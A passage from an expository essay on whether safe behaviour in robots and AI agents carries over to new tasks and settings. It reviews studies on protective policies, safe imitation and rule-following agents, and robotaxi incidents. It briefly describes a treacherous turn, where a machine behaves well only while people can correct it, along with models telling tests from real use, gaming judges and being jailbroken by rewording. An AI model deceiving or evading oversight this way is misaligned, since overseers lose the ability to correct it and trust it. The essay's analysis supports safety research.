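Testers who observe the machine when it has ten options will probably see nothing wrong. The calculation pessimistically assumes that every harmful option beats every harmless one.

Arbital distinguishes this from a treacherous turn, in which the machine's own estimate of V(π₁) is already negative while people's estimate is positive. The machine behaves well because it expects people to correct it if it doesn't, and it stops behaving well when they can no longer correct it.

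### Does broader training solve the problem?

The natural reply is that varied training removes the wrong rules. Every kitchen with something other than mugs on the rack counts against "empty the rack", and the CoinRun result suggests that a few such cases can be enough. The apple-collecting agent also supports this, because when it trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The reply does not require training to eliminate all 17 million rules in the kitchen example, because a learning algorithm is far more likely to arrive at some of them than at others.

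But the variation has to be of the right kind. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty that designers must anticipate every relevant kind of variation, including changes in conditions that stayed constant during training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

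New options make this harder. In the table, varied training that makes harmful options ten times rarer lowers the risk at 1,000 options from 63% to 10%, but the risk returns to 63% at 10,000 options. Broader training can keep the risk down only if it improves the machine's aim at least as fast as the machine gains options. It might, because a robot that has learned not to endanger people may apply that lesson to windows without having practised with one.

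Shah and colleagues suggest measuring progress by varying features that were fixed in training, one at a time, and counting how many make the agent pursue a wrong aim. The same test could add new tools or actions. Engineers could train a series of robots, each on more kinds of variation than the last, and keep some features and tools out of training entirely. If wrong aims became steadily rarer across the series when the robots were tested with the unfamiliar features and tools, that would support broader training. If they became rarer only for the kinds of variation included in training, or if robots that had passed every earlier test failed when given a new tool, that would support Yudkowsky's argument.

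Detecting a treacherous turn would require different evidence, because a well-meaning machine and a deceptive one would both pass the test. Researchers would have to examine the machine's internal computation, and Shah and colleagues warn that selecting machines by such examinations could produce one that deceives the examiners too. The robot policies tested on LIBERO show no sign of the planning that a treacherous turn requires, but Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading language models can tell artificial tests from real use.

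## Does safe behaviour carry over better or worse than task skill?

The agent in CoinRun kept its skill in new levels but pursued the wrong aim. Researchers have found evidence that safe behaviour can be lost in the same way, and also that it can survive where skill fails. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained simulated legged robots only to stay upright, and they mostly did so in new environments where the same robots soon fell if they tried to run. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate teachers that did their tasks safely. On new tasks, these agents copied their teachers much less accurately than did agents whose teachers ignored safety.

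### A policy trained only to stay upright

Yu and colleagues trained two policies for each robot. The task policy earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for large motor commands. The protective policy earned a fixed reward for every step in which the robot stayed safe, and lost reward for large commands and for working against the task, for example by walking backwards. A robot counted as safe if nothing but its feet touched the ground, its body stayed above a minimum height and it did not tilt too far.

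A protective policy has to take over in the middle of a run, when the robot may already be moving fast, so its training started from situations that the task policy had reached with random noise added to its actions. Both policies trained with domain randomisation. For three of the four robots, the tests used a different physics simulator and added a delay of 8 to 50 milliseconds that training had not included. The fourth robot, a simulated A1, trained on flat ground and was tested on climbing a series of low steps with a limit on its motor power.

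The researchers compared how well the two policies generalised by running each one 200 times on the first three robots. The table gives the average run length as a share of the 1,000-step maximum, and the share of its training return that each policy kept in the new environments.

| Robot | Run length, task policy | Run length, protective policy | Return kept, task policy | Return kept, protective policy |
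|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 29% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 14% | 94% |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.17 | 0.97 | 39% | 95% |

In the new environment, the hopper's protective policy lasted only three quarters of a full run but kept 99% of its return from the training simulator. Because it earns most of its return by staying safe, it had probably fallen about as early in training, and the new environment probably barely affected its performance.

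The two policies faced different problems, however. The protective policy did not have to go anywhere, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it learned to bring the robot into stable poses, such as standing upright, which are less sensitive to changes in physics. The task policy's reward did not cap speed for these three robots, so training favoured running as fast as possible in the simulator, which probably left little margin for error. A policy trained to walk slowly might have lost less performance. Yu and colleagues assumed from the start that a protective policy would generalise better than a task policy, and they warn that this may not hold for other problems.

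### Switching between the two policies

A robot that only stands upright is of little use, so Yu and colleagues combined the protective policy with the task policy. The robot runs the task policy while it is safe enough and switches to the protective policy otherwise. Averaging the two policies' actions would probably have produced movements that were neither useful nor safe.

To decide when to switch, the robot needs an estimate of how safe it is. Training the protective policy with reinforcement learning already produces one in the form of a value function, which predicts the return the policy will earn from each state. But this prediction applies only if the protective policy chooses the very next action. Suppose a robot is running fast and leaning forward. The protective policy might still save it by acting now, so the predicted return is high, but one more running step could make recovery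 impossible.

Yu and colleagues therefore trained a one-step safety estimator. They ran the task policy for one step from each of many simulated states and recorded the protective policy's predicted return from the resulting state. The estimator learned to predict this return from the robot's observations before the step. It thus estimates how safe the robot will be if it takes one more step towards its task and then tries only to stay upright.

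With a single threshold, the robot often switched between the policies and reached states that were unfamiliar to both. The final design has two thresholds. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, for example, the robot runs its task policy until the estimate falls below 0.4. The protective policy then stays in control until the estimate rises above 0.7.

The right thresholds depend on the new environment. Tuning them in the training simulator would probably produce a robot that used only the task policy, because that policy works well there. The search instead starts in the new environment with both thresholds at 1, so that only the protective policy acts. After each trial, it slightly lowers the first threshold, below which the protective policy takes over. When a trial is unsafe, it raises that threshold by one step. It then lowers the second threshold, above which the task policy resumes, in the same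 way until another trial is unsafe or the two thresholds meet. The search returns the thresholds with the best task score and includes at most two unsafe trials, but the robot could still fall later.

The table compares average task scores in the new environments.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with domain randomisation | 402 | 290 | 1,000 | 475 |
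| The same, with four times the reward for staying upright | 681 | 538 | 1,339 | 551 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 966 | 193 | 626 | 361 |
| Switching, using the protective policy's value function | 1,081 | 1,390 | 1,383 | 1,246 |
| Switching, using the one-step safety estimator | 1,701 | 1,402 | 1,656 | 1,282 |
| The same, with a different search for thresholds | 2,093 | 1,537 | 1,947 | 1,616 |

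Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains one policy to maximise task reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Switching between a task policy and a protective policy scored better than any method that used a single policy. The one-step estimator helped most with the hopper and Walker2D. Yu and colleagues think this is because less stable robots rely more on the protective policy, so a single step of the task policy is more likely to undo the protective policy's effect.

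The last row shows the results for Bayesian optimisation, a general method that chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. It found better thresholds for all four robots but averaged between 7 and 10 unsafe trials, out of at most 20. Its higher scores suggest the trade-off between task and protection is less regular than the cautious search assumes. When Yu and colleagues allowed both searches the same number of unsafe trials, the cautious one did better.

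The hopper's forward speed and body tilt best predicted which policy it used at each moment. The protective policy tended to take over when the robot was moving fast and leaning forward. This makes sense because a hopper in that state is about to fall forward whatever it weighs.

### Imitating a safe teacher

Slutzky and colleagues study safety as part of carrying out a task. They distinguish risk avoidance (staying out of a known set of forbidden states) from risk handling (coping with unavoidable disturbances, such as a gust of wind, without losing much reward). In their experiments, one teacher does a task while taking risk avoidance, risk handling or both into account, another does the same task while ignoring safety, and a student learns to imitate one of the two teachers.

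The paper measures generalisation by imitation error, the difference between the student's action and the teacher's in the same situation and on the same task. It does not compare rewards because safety requirements can change how much reward is available. A teacher that flies round an obstacle takes longer to arrive than one that flies through it, so its student would earn less reward even if it imitated the teacher perfectly.

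In the main robot experiment, a simulated four-rotor drone had two seconds to fly towards a target position. The first of three teachers flew straight there. The second avoided 25 forbidden cubes, which stayed in the same places throughout. The third had trained against another network that pushed the drone in the most harmful way it could find, with a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight. The students received the drone's state and the target position. They learned from 3,000 examples covering 30 targets, and the researchers then tested them on 10 other targets.

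| Teacher | Error on familiar targets | Error on new targets | Typical difference from the teacher on new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 | 5% |
| Avoids the cubes | 0.61 | 145 | 12% |
| Withstands the force | 0.71 | 194 | 14% |

Each error in the two middle columns is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. Taking the square root gives the percentages in the last column. On familiar targets (those in the training set), the typical difference was below 1% for all three students, so the safe teachers were about as easy to copy on those targets.

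None of these figures is a crash rate. Suppose a forbidden cube stands between the drone and a row of targets. The teacher passes the cube on the left to reach targets on the left and on the right to reach the others, so its action changes abruptly somewhere in the middle of the row. A student that averages the two routes flies straight into the cube, yet its imitation error is smaller at every point than that of a student that passes safely on the wrong side. The students were also tested on situations from the teachers' flights rather than their own, so the test could not show errors building up as they did for the estimator in *Preparing for the Unknown*.

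The other agent was a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which learned to enter customer records in a web application by imitating a much larger model, GPT-5.2. For the safe version, GPT-5.2 received rules, such as to warn the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number without exactly ten digits. LLaMA-3.2-1B never received the rules and had to infer them from 24 training tasks. On new records for those tasks, it chose a different action from its teacher 16.5% of the time if the teacher was safe and 15.8% if it was not. On six new tasks, these rates rose to 25.9% and 16.9%.

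This gap is smaller than the quadcopter's, but an average over all actions can understate it. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions to do the work the unsafe one did in 2,349, so about 12% of its actions were extra steps, presumably mostly warnings. If the safe teacher's student got its other actions wrong at the same rate as the unsafe teacher's student, it would have had to get about 22% of the extra steps wrong on familiar tasks and about 91% on new ones. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same share of extra steps in both sets of tasks. Also, an action counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly, so a suitable warning in different words counted as an error.

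### Why the safe action may be harder to predict

Slutzky and colleagues argue that better training might not remove this gap, because the relationship between a task and the safe way of doing it can be more complicated than the relationship between the task and the ordinary way. They make the argument precise for a standard problem in control theory. In one dimension, let x be a robot's distance from its planned path. At each step,

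x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,

where u is the robot's correction and w is an outside disturbance. A is the share of the deviation that would remain after one step without any correction, B is the effect of a correction and D the effect of a disturbance. The robot pays a cost of Qx² + Ru² at each step, so Q says how much the deviation matters and R how much the effort matters. The task is the value of Q. A robot painting a line, for example, would have a higher Q than one crossing an empty yard.

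The ordinary optimal controller minimises the expected cost when disturbances average to zero, while the safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Both set the correction in proportion to the deviation, u = Kx, where the gain K depends on the task. A student that has learned the correct K for some values of Q has to predict it for others.

The difficulty depends partly on how fast the gain K changes with Q. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in K to the corresponding change in Q. If the constant is 0.5 and the nearest training task differs from the new one by 0.1, reusing its gain gives an error of at most 0.05. A larger constant allows a larger error at the same distance.

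Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the constant for the safe controller relative to the constant for the ordinary one:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) × Lip(K_unsafe).

In general A, B and R are matrices, and the double bars measure their size. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the three matrices have their most extreme effects in the same direction. In one dimension there is only one direction, so α is 1 and the factor becomes

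1 / ( A (2 + 4B²/R) ).

With B = 0.5 and R = 1, the bracket equals 3 and the factor is 1/(3A). If A is 0.1, the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times that of the ordinary one. If A is 0.35, the factor is about 0.95, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller's constant is larger. This value of A still satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which allow A up to about 0.36 for these values of B and R.

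The true ratio can also be calculated in one dimension. The proof includes an exact formula for the safe gain. Its size is BQ / (R(1 − A)) until it reaches A/B, where the correction cancels the entire remaining deviation, and it stays at A/B for all higher Q. The standard formula for the ordinary gain is steepest at Q = 0, where its slope is AB / (R(1 − A²)). Dividing the safe gain's steepest slope, B / (R(1 − A)), by this slope gives (1 + A)/A, which is 11 when A is 0.1 and about 3.9 when A is 0.35. So the safe controller's constant is larger in both cases, and the theorem's factor is only conservative.

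But a larger constant doesn't always mean a harder function to learn. When A is 0.1, the safe gain grows from 0 to 0.20 as Q goes from 0 to 0.36, while the ordinary gain reaches only about 0.04 even at Q = 1. For small Q, both gains are almost exactly proportional to Q, and the safe gain is about 11 times as large. A student that reuses the gain of a nearby task therefore makes an error about 11 times as large with the safe controller, but the error is the same percentage of the gain. In this simplest case, the difference in the constants mostly reflects how strongly the safe controller reacts.

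The experiments are stronger evidence because they measure each error relative to the size of the correct answer. In ten-dimensional systems, a student that learned the safe mapping directly from about 64,000 tasks had a typical error of about 36% on new tasks, compared with about 4% for the ordinary mapping. In four-dimensional systems, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently larger for the safe controller, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

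Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They studied only imitation, and other ways of training safe agents might give different results. Their theory covers only linear systems, and addresses risk handling but not risk avoidance. It lets the task change Q but not R, assumes unlimited training data and requires several technical conditions. It bounds the Lipschitz constant and relies on other research to link that constant to generalisation.

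### Can both results be right?

Yu and colleagues changed the physics but not the task, and Slutzky and colleagues did the reverse. A protective policy does not receive the task as an input, so giving the robot a new destination could not have affected it. The studies also compared different policies. One compared staying safe with doing a task, and the other compared doing a task safely with doing it in any way that works.

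One explanation, inferred from the two papers together but stated in neither, is that safe behaviour carries over well when nearly the same response is safe in every context, and badly when the right response depends on the task and the surroundings together. A legged robot that tips forward has to stop its fall and get its feet under its body, and the details depend only a little on its weight or the floor. But whether a drone should turn left depends on both where it is going and where the obstacles are.

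The number of cases a robot must learn depends on how the safe response varies with its task and surroundings. Suppose a delivery robot has 20 destinations and works in 50 arrangements of furniture. If one response is safe everywhere, the robot can learn it from a single case. If the safe route depends on the particular combination, the robot has 1,000 cases to learn. If the robot's steering is the sum of one amount set by the destination and another set by the furniture, 69 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out the rest. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. A representation in which the effects add up would do this.

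Some of Yu and colleagues' results support the explanation. CPO is the closest of their methods to a safe teacher because it trains a single policy to do the task safely. In the new environments, it scored lower than ordinary training with domain randomisation on three of the four robots. Raising the reward for staying upright, which also produced a single policy for both purposes, improved the scores of all four robots, but they remained well below the scores for switching. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure task performance, not just falls.

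The student for the quadcopter that had to withstand a force had the largest error of all on new targets. This is harder to explain, because this version had no obstacles and resisting a push seems much like staying upright. One possible reason is that the drone still had to reach its target while something pushed it, so its safe action depended on both the target and the push. A drone trained only to hover in the same conditions would be the right comparison for the legged robots, but the study did not include one.

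Safe behaviour can fail to carry over even when the safety requirement stays the same. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms, including CPO, that train a policy to stay within a safety limit. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, and for every patient they had to keep blood glucose from going too low or too high. Policies that met the limit with their training patients often broke it with new ones, for all the types of diabetes and age groups in the study. A dose that is right for one patient can be dangerous for another, and the policies could not observe the differences in metabolism that determine this.

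Slutzky and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that safety can fail to generalise even when task skill does. The study does not separate the two very well, because keeping glucose in range is both the task and most of the safety requirement. It is useful for comparison with the legged robots because the aim stays fixed while the safe action varies with the individual. The legged robots also had a constant aim, but their response was nearly constant too, and the explanation depends on that nearly constant response.

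Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety without retraining the policies. They added a shield, a program that checks a policy's proposed actions before anyone carries them out. The shield combines several learned models of how glucose changes, using weights fitted to the patient's own data. It predicts the effect of each likely dose over the following hours and makes dangerous doses less likely to be chosen. If glucose falls below 60 milligrams per decilitre, the shield recommends sugar and blocks insulin, whatever the models predict.

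For two strong algorithms, one of them CPO, the shield raised the time simulated patients spent in the target range by 13 to 14%. This also fits the explanation, because the part of the system that depends on the patient now receives information about the patient. The rule for low glucose can be the same for every patient because sugar is the right response for all of them. Between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, however, the researchers left decisions to the original policy, because small prediction errors had made the shield overreact in that range.

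Researchers could test the explanation by training four drones: one to hover, one to reach targets, one to reach them in wind and one to reach them among obstacles. They could change the physics, the targets and the obstacles separately and count each drone's crashes. If the explanation is right, hovering would still work after all three changes, and flying among obstacles would suffer most when targets and obstacles appeared in new combinations. The explanation would be wrong if hovering failed as often as the other skills, or if flying among obstacles carried over as well as flying in open air.

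### When the agent receives the rules

Slutzky and colleagues' students had to infer what was safe from examples, without receiving the rules or the positions of the cubes. But a universal policy's context can include the safety requirements. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave language-model agents their rules in the instructions for each task, during both training and testing. For example, the rules might limit how often an agent could use a paid service or require it to renew its evidence before publishing a report.

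Agents could always finish these tasks within the rules, but breaking the rules could earn more reward. One set of agents was trained on task reward alone. The other set also lost 1 point for any run in which an agent broke a rule, even if it later corrected the result. An ideal agent would follow the rules if the penalty exceeded the extra reward from breaking them. For example, if the best permitted run earns 0.6 and the best forbidden run earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted run the better choice.

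Agents trained with the penalty on tasks about limited resources were then tested on 32 tasks of an unfamiliar kind, in which the evidence requirements changed during the task. They finished without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone. They also adjusted their caution when the instructions gave them wider permission, so they had not simply learned to do less.

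This shows that learned safety can carry over to new kinds of task, at least for agents that read their rules. Reading the rules may not be the reason, because Shen also used a larger model than Slutzky and colleagues, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The comparison may also overstate the penalty's benefit, because training on task reward alone made violations more common in other tasks and may have done so here. A robot also cannot read most of the facts that make an action dangerous, such as the weight of a pan.

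Whichever explanation is right, an agent's success at new tasks is poor evidence that it does them safely. In Shen's 32 unfamiliar tasks, both sets of agents did all of the required work, but one set broke the rules in nearly half of its attempts. A test that checked only the finished work would have found no difference between them. Slutzky and colleagues add that safe behaviour in new situations within a familiar task is also poor evidence of safety in new tasks.

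## Is any rule or action safe in every setting?

Shen wrote separate rules for each task. One short list that suited every robot and building would be easier to write and check, and chatbot training suggests that such a list might exist. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, because the explanation is dangerous in any setting.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need guardrails that take context into account. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (Penn Engineering, 2026), an account of the paper from the university where several of its authors work, gives the example of a robot that may safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez (2026), a co-author of the paper, points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that the tilt, flow rate and path of the movement are the same in both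 cases.

A rule based only on the robot's movement must either allow or forbid pouring hot water, regardless of whether someone's hand is in the way. If it allows pouring, the robot may scald someone, and if it forbids pouring, the robot cannot make tea. A rule based only on the wording of the request has the same problem, because the request may be the same in both cases. The rule has to mention the hand, and the robot has to know where the hand is.

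### Three lines of defence

Robey and colleagues propose three lines of defence. The first is an "AI constitution", a set of explicit rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request). The second is safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. The third is training on data that include information about safety, to help the robot learn when an action is safe.

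For the kettle, the constitution might forbid pouring hot liquid on people. A later check could compare the spout's planned position with the positions of any hands the camera has found, and the training data could include mugs with hands near them. According to Penn Engineering, older robots often needed only to shut down at preset limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 5% of dangerous pours, independently of one another, all three will miss the same pour about once in 8,000 dangerous pours. But all three may depend on the same camera to find the hand. If steam hides the hand from that camera in 1% of dangerous pours, at least 1% will get past all three layers.

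*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety concerns physical limits, such as whether the arm can hold a full kettle steady. Decision safety concerns whether the action suits the situation, and human-centred safety concerns whether it fits what people intend and expect. Engineers can state many physical limits in advance as numbers, but whether the robot should pour at all depends on who is in the kitchen and what they are doing.

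### What a policy should ignore

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) seems to recommend the opposite, since it aims for safe behaviour that stays the same across contexts. Its starting point is that a language model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply when the same request is reworded. The paper uses "context" to mean the wording and format of a prompt, which should not affect whether the model helps.

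The paper represents a prompt as s = g(z, c), where z is the intent and c is the form it takes. The risk R_c is the expected negative reward for prompts of form c. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these risks, so a model can reach a low total by doing very well on some forms and badly on others. The researchers want a model that behaves equally well on every form.

Penalising differences in a model's performance between forms of prompt can make the model worse. Suppose it responds well to 90% of multiple-choice questions and 60% of open-ended requests. A penalty on the squared difference is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Training can reduce this to zero by raising the open-ended score to 90%, or by lowering the multiple-choice score to 60%. The open-ended score is also less trustworthy. A program can check multiple-choice answers, but another model usually judges open-ended ones, and the model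 in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* presents a method called Anchor Invariance Regularization, which treats the checkable questions as an anchor. The algorithm holds the anchor's score fixed when it calculates how to reduce the penalty, so the penalty can only pull the open-ended score towards the anchor's score. The paper reports that, in tests of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the method improved accuracy across groups of related prompts by 12.71% on familiar kinds of data and consistency by 33.49% on unfamiliar ones.

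This aim is compatible with the argument about robots. A safe policy responds to differences that affect the right action and ignores the rest. A robot should treat "fill the mug" and "I'd like some tea" the same way, and should hold back in both cases if a hand is over the mug. Some robots fail to ignore wording, and attackers have exploited this to make them carry out dangerous requests they would normally refuse.

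These two kinds of variation are hard to tell apart. To group prompts by intent, someone first has to decide which ones share an intent, and a small change in wording can matter. "Fill the mug" and "fill the child's mug" differ by one word, but the second request calls for cooler water.

The same feature can be irrelevant to a robot in one task and essential in another. The LIBERO policies correctly treated a recoloured mug as a mug. But in a hospital, the colour of a bag may show that it contains infectious waste. If engineers randomise every colour in a simulator while keeping the correct action the same, they train the robot to ignore colour. This makes the robot more reliable in a kitchen, but it could be dangerous in a hospital if the robot handles infectious waste like ordinary rubbish.

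More data of the same kind may not help, just as the delivery robot could not learn from one building what its flashing lights meant. If every bag in training holds laundry, nothing in the data shows that colour could matter.

### Tests of written rules

People can put some of this missing knowledge into words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of test questions about text and images, to measure how well AI models judge what is safe in a given situation. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story *Runaround* is about a conflict between a robot's safety rules and its performance.

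Asimov wrote a few abstract laws by hand. The benchmark team instead started from particular undesirable situations, using AI models to write rules against them and then to summarise those rules into a constitution. The team also tried several ways of amending the rules automatically, and found that this could bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's, whether people or AI models had written the original rules.

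Amending the rules tended to make them more general. Suppose a robot's first rule is not to put a hot pan on a wooden table. A more general version would be not to put hot objects on surfaces that heat can damage. The new rule also covers plastic worktops and glass shelves, but the robot now has to work out which surfaces heat can damage, when before it only had to recognize a hot pan and a wooden table.

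A rule can be general enough to hold almost everywhere and still give a robot little guidance. Asimov's best-known law, that a robot may not injure a human being, applies equally to the mug and the hand, but the robot must still work out which movement would injure someone. Even this law needs interpretation, since a surgical robot has to cut its patients.

The ASIMOV questions test judgement, which is only part of safe behaviour. A model might correctly answer that pouring water on a hand is wrong, yet fail to detect the hand when controlling a robot arm. It might also break a rule it has learned, as many of Shen's agents did.

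### Rules that differ between communities

Some rules depend on the people around the robot as well as the objects. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think designers should expect ethical disagreement to last. They reject the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time and information. In their view, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its context, for instance by being blunt where people value tact.

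Leibo and colleagues' "appropriateness framework" has four principles. Designers should ground a system's behaviour in its context, let communities customise it, keep adapting it as norms change, and spread authority over it among several bodies. They give universal rules a smaller role but deny that every act is acceptable. They accept that people widely condemn some extreme acts, such as war crimes, though they regard this condemnation as a product of history rather than a timeless truth.

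They also explain why a machine might struggle to find the rules that matter everywhere. People often follow customs without knowing what the customs achieve, and they may punish someone as much for breaking a "silly" rule as for breaking an important one. Imagine a robot in a care home where the staff complain just as loudly when it enters a room without knocking as when it leaves a walking frame out of a patient's reach. The robot can't learn from these complaints that only the second mistake is likely to cause a fall. In a home where nobody knocks, it should stop knocking but still leave walking frames within reach.

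The argument is weakest for direct physical harm. Boiling water burns skin in every community, so there is little reason for communities to have different rules about pouring it on people. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might settle from disagreements between incompatible values. A disagreement about how hot water can be before it burns is of the first kind. Whether a robot may restrain a confused patient who is walking towards the stairs depends partly on how people weigh safety against freedom. Two hospitals could reasonably give the robot different instructions.

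### Stopping after a collision

Even if every useful rule needs interpretation, a simple action might be safe without it. Barez wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A strict zone would prevent a robot from handing someone a mug or helping a patient to stand. Stopping is a more promising candidate for an action that is safe everywhere, and driverless taxis have tested it in public.

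On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) sent the state regulator a report on its handling of the accident, along with a technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before its final stop.

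Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the woman was. The software located the collision using tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. It classified the impact as a side collision, so the car moved to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

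The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting this as a place to stop. The woman's body was resisting the movement of one wheel, and the car stopped only after it detected that this wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

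The software had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the decision to pull over. After a collision, the car treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. This rule was cautious, but the car still did the wrong thing because the rule's other input, the position of the impact, was incorrect.

Cruise designed the pullover to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, in this case a stop away from traffic. Koopman objects to the name because the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. He thinks the car should at least have waited briefly for a remote operator, and should not have moved until it had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

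His case for waiting is strong even if blocking a lane does real harm. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for the minute an operator needs to look. Pulling over at once is then better only if the chance that a person is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The car's software can't establish that the chance is that low just after hitting what is presumed to be a person.

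Cruise's ranking of technical faults shows why its engineers did not make the car always stop where it was, even though the accident could be taken as evidence for that rule. The ranking had five levels. With the mildest faults, the car could keep working for the rest of the day, and with the next level it could complete its trip. After more serious faults, it was to pull over, or to slow down gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. Only the most serious faults called for a quick stop in the lane.

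These choices make sense because a stopped car can cause a second crash or block an emergency vehicle. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for stopping in traffic may have influenced Cruise's choice to move the car so quickly.

### Stopping in a power cut

Two years later, many driverless cars stopped in traffic at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

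Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., so answers took longer and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo workers or others had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights and some had ordinary causes such as congestion.

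*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A fourth was in firefighters' way when they reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo described.

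Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a March hearing, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that the city's emergency crews were having to move too many stalled cars.

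Neither count measures harm directly. Waymo's 1,593 stops include many that probably inconvenienced nobody, while the city's count of 42 incidents omits cases that busy workers did not record. SFMTA also accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from the effects of the power cut. But the delayed ambulance shows that standing still can endanger people.

The company adopted these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. One car that waits two minutes at a quiet junction does little harm. Whether the same stop is safe on a busy evening depends on what is behind the car, how long it will wait and how many other cars are waiting too. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the software treats each car independently.

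Waymo's main remedies give its policy and its staff more context. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so its cars cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert. During the 2025 blackout, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Pulling over was a reasonable way to clear the streets then, but in 2023 a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

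### Cutting the power to a humanoid

A car at least stays upright when it stops, but a walking humanoid needs its motors to stay on its feet. Many factory robots have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors at once, which engineers call a Category 0 stop. This usually works for an arm bolted to the floor, but Machine Design's trade article *Beyond the Collision* warns that it could make matters worse for a walking humanoid.

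A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a stiff pole that pivots at the foot, with all its weight at height L. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, grows almost exponentially. With L at one metre, a lean of 2° reaches 20° in just under a second. A real humanoid may collapse sooner, because its knees and hips can fold when their motors lose power.

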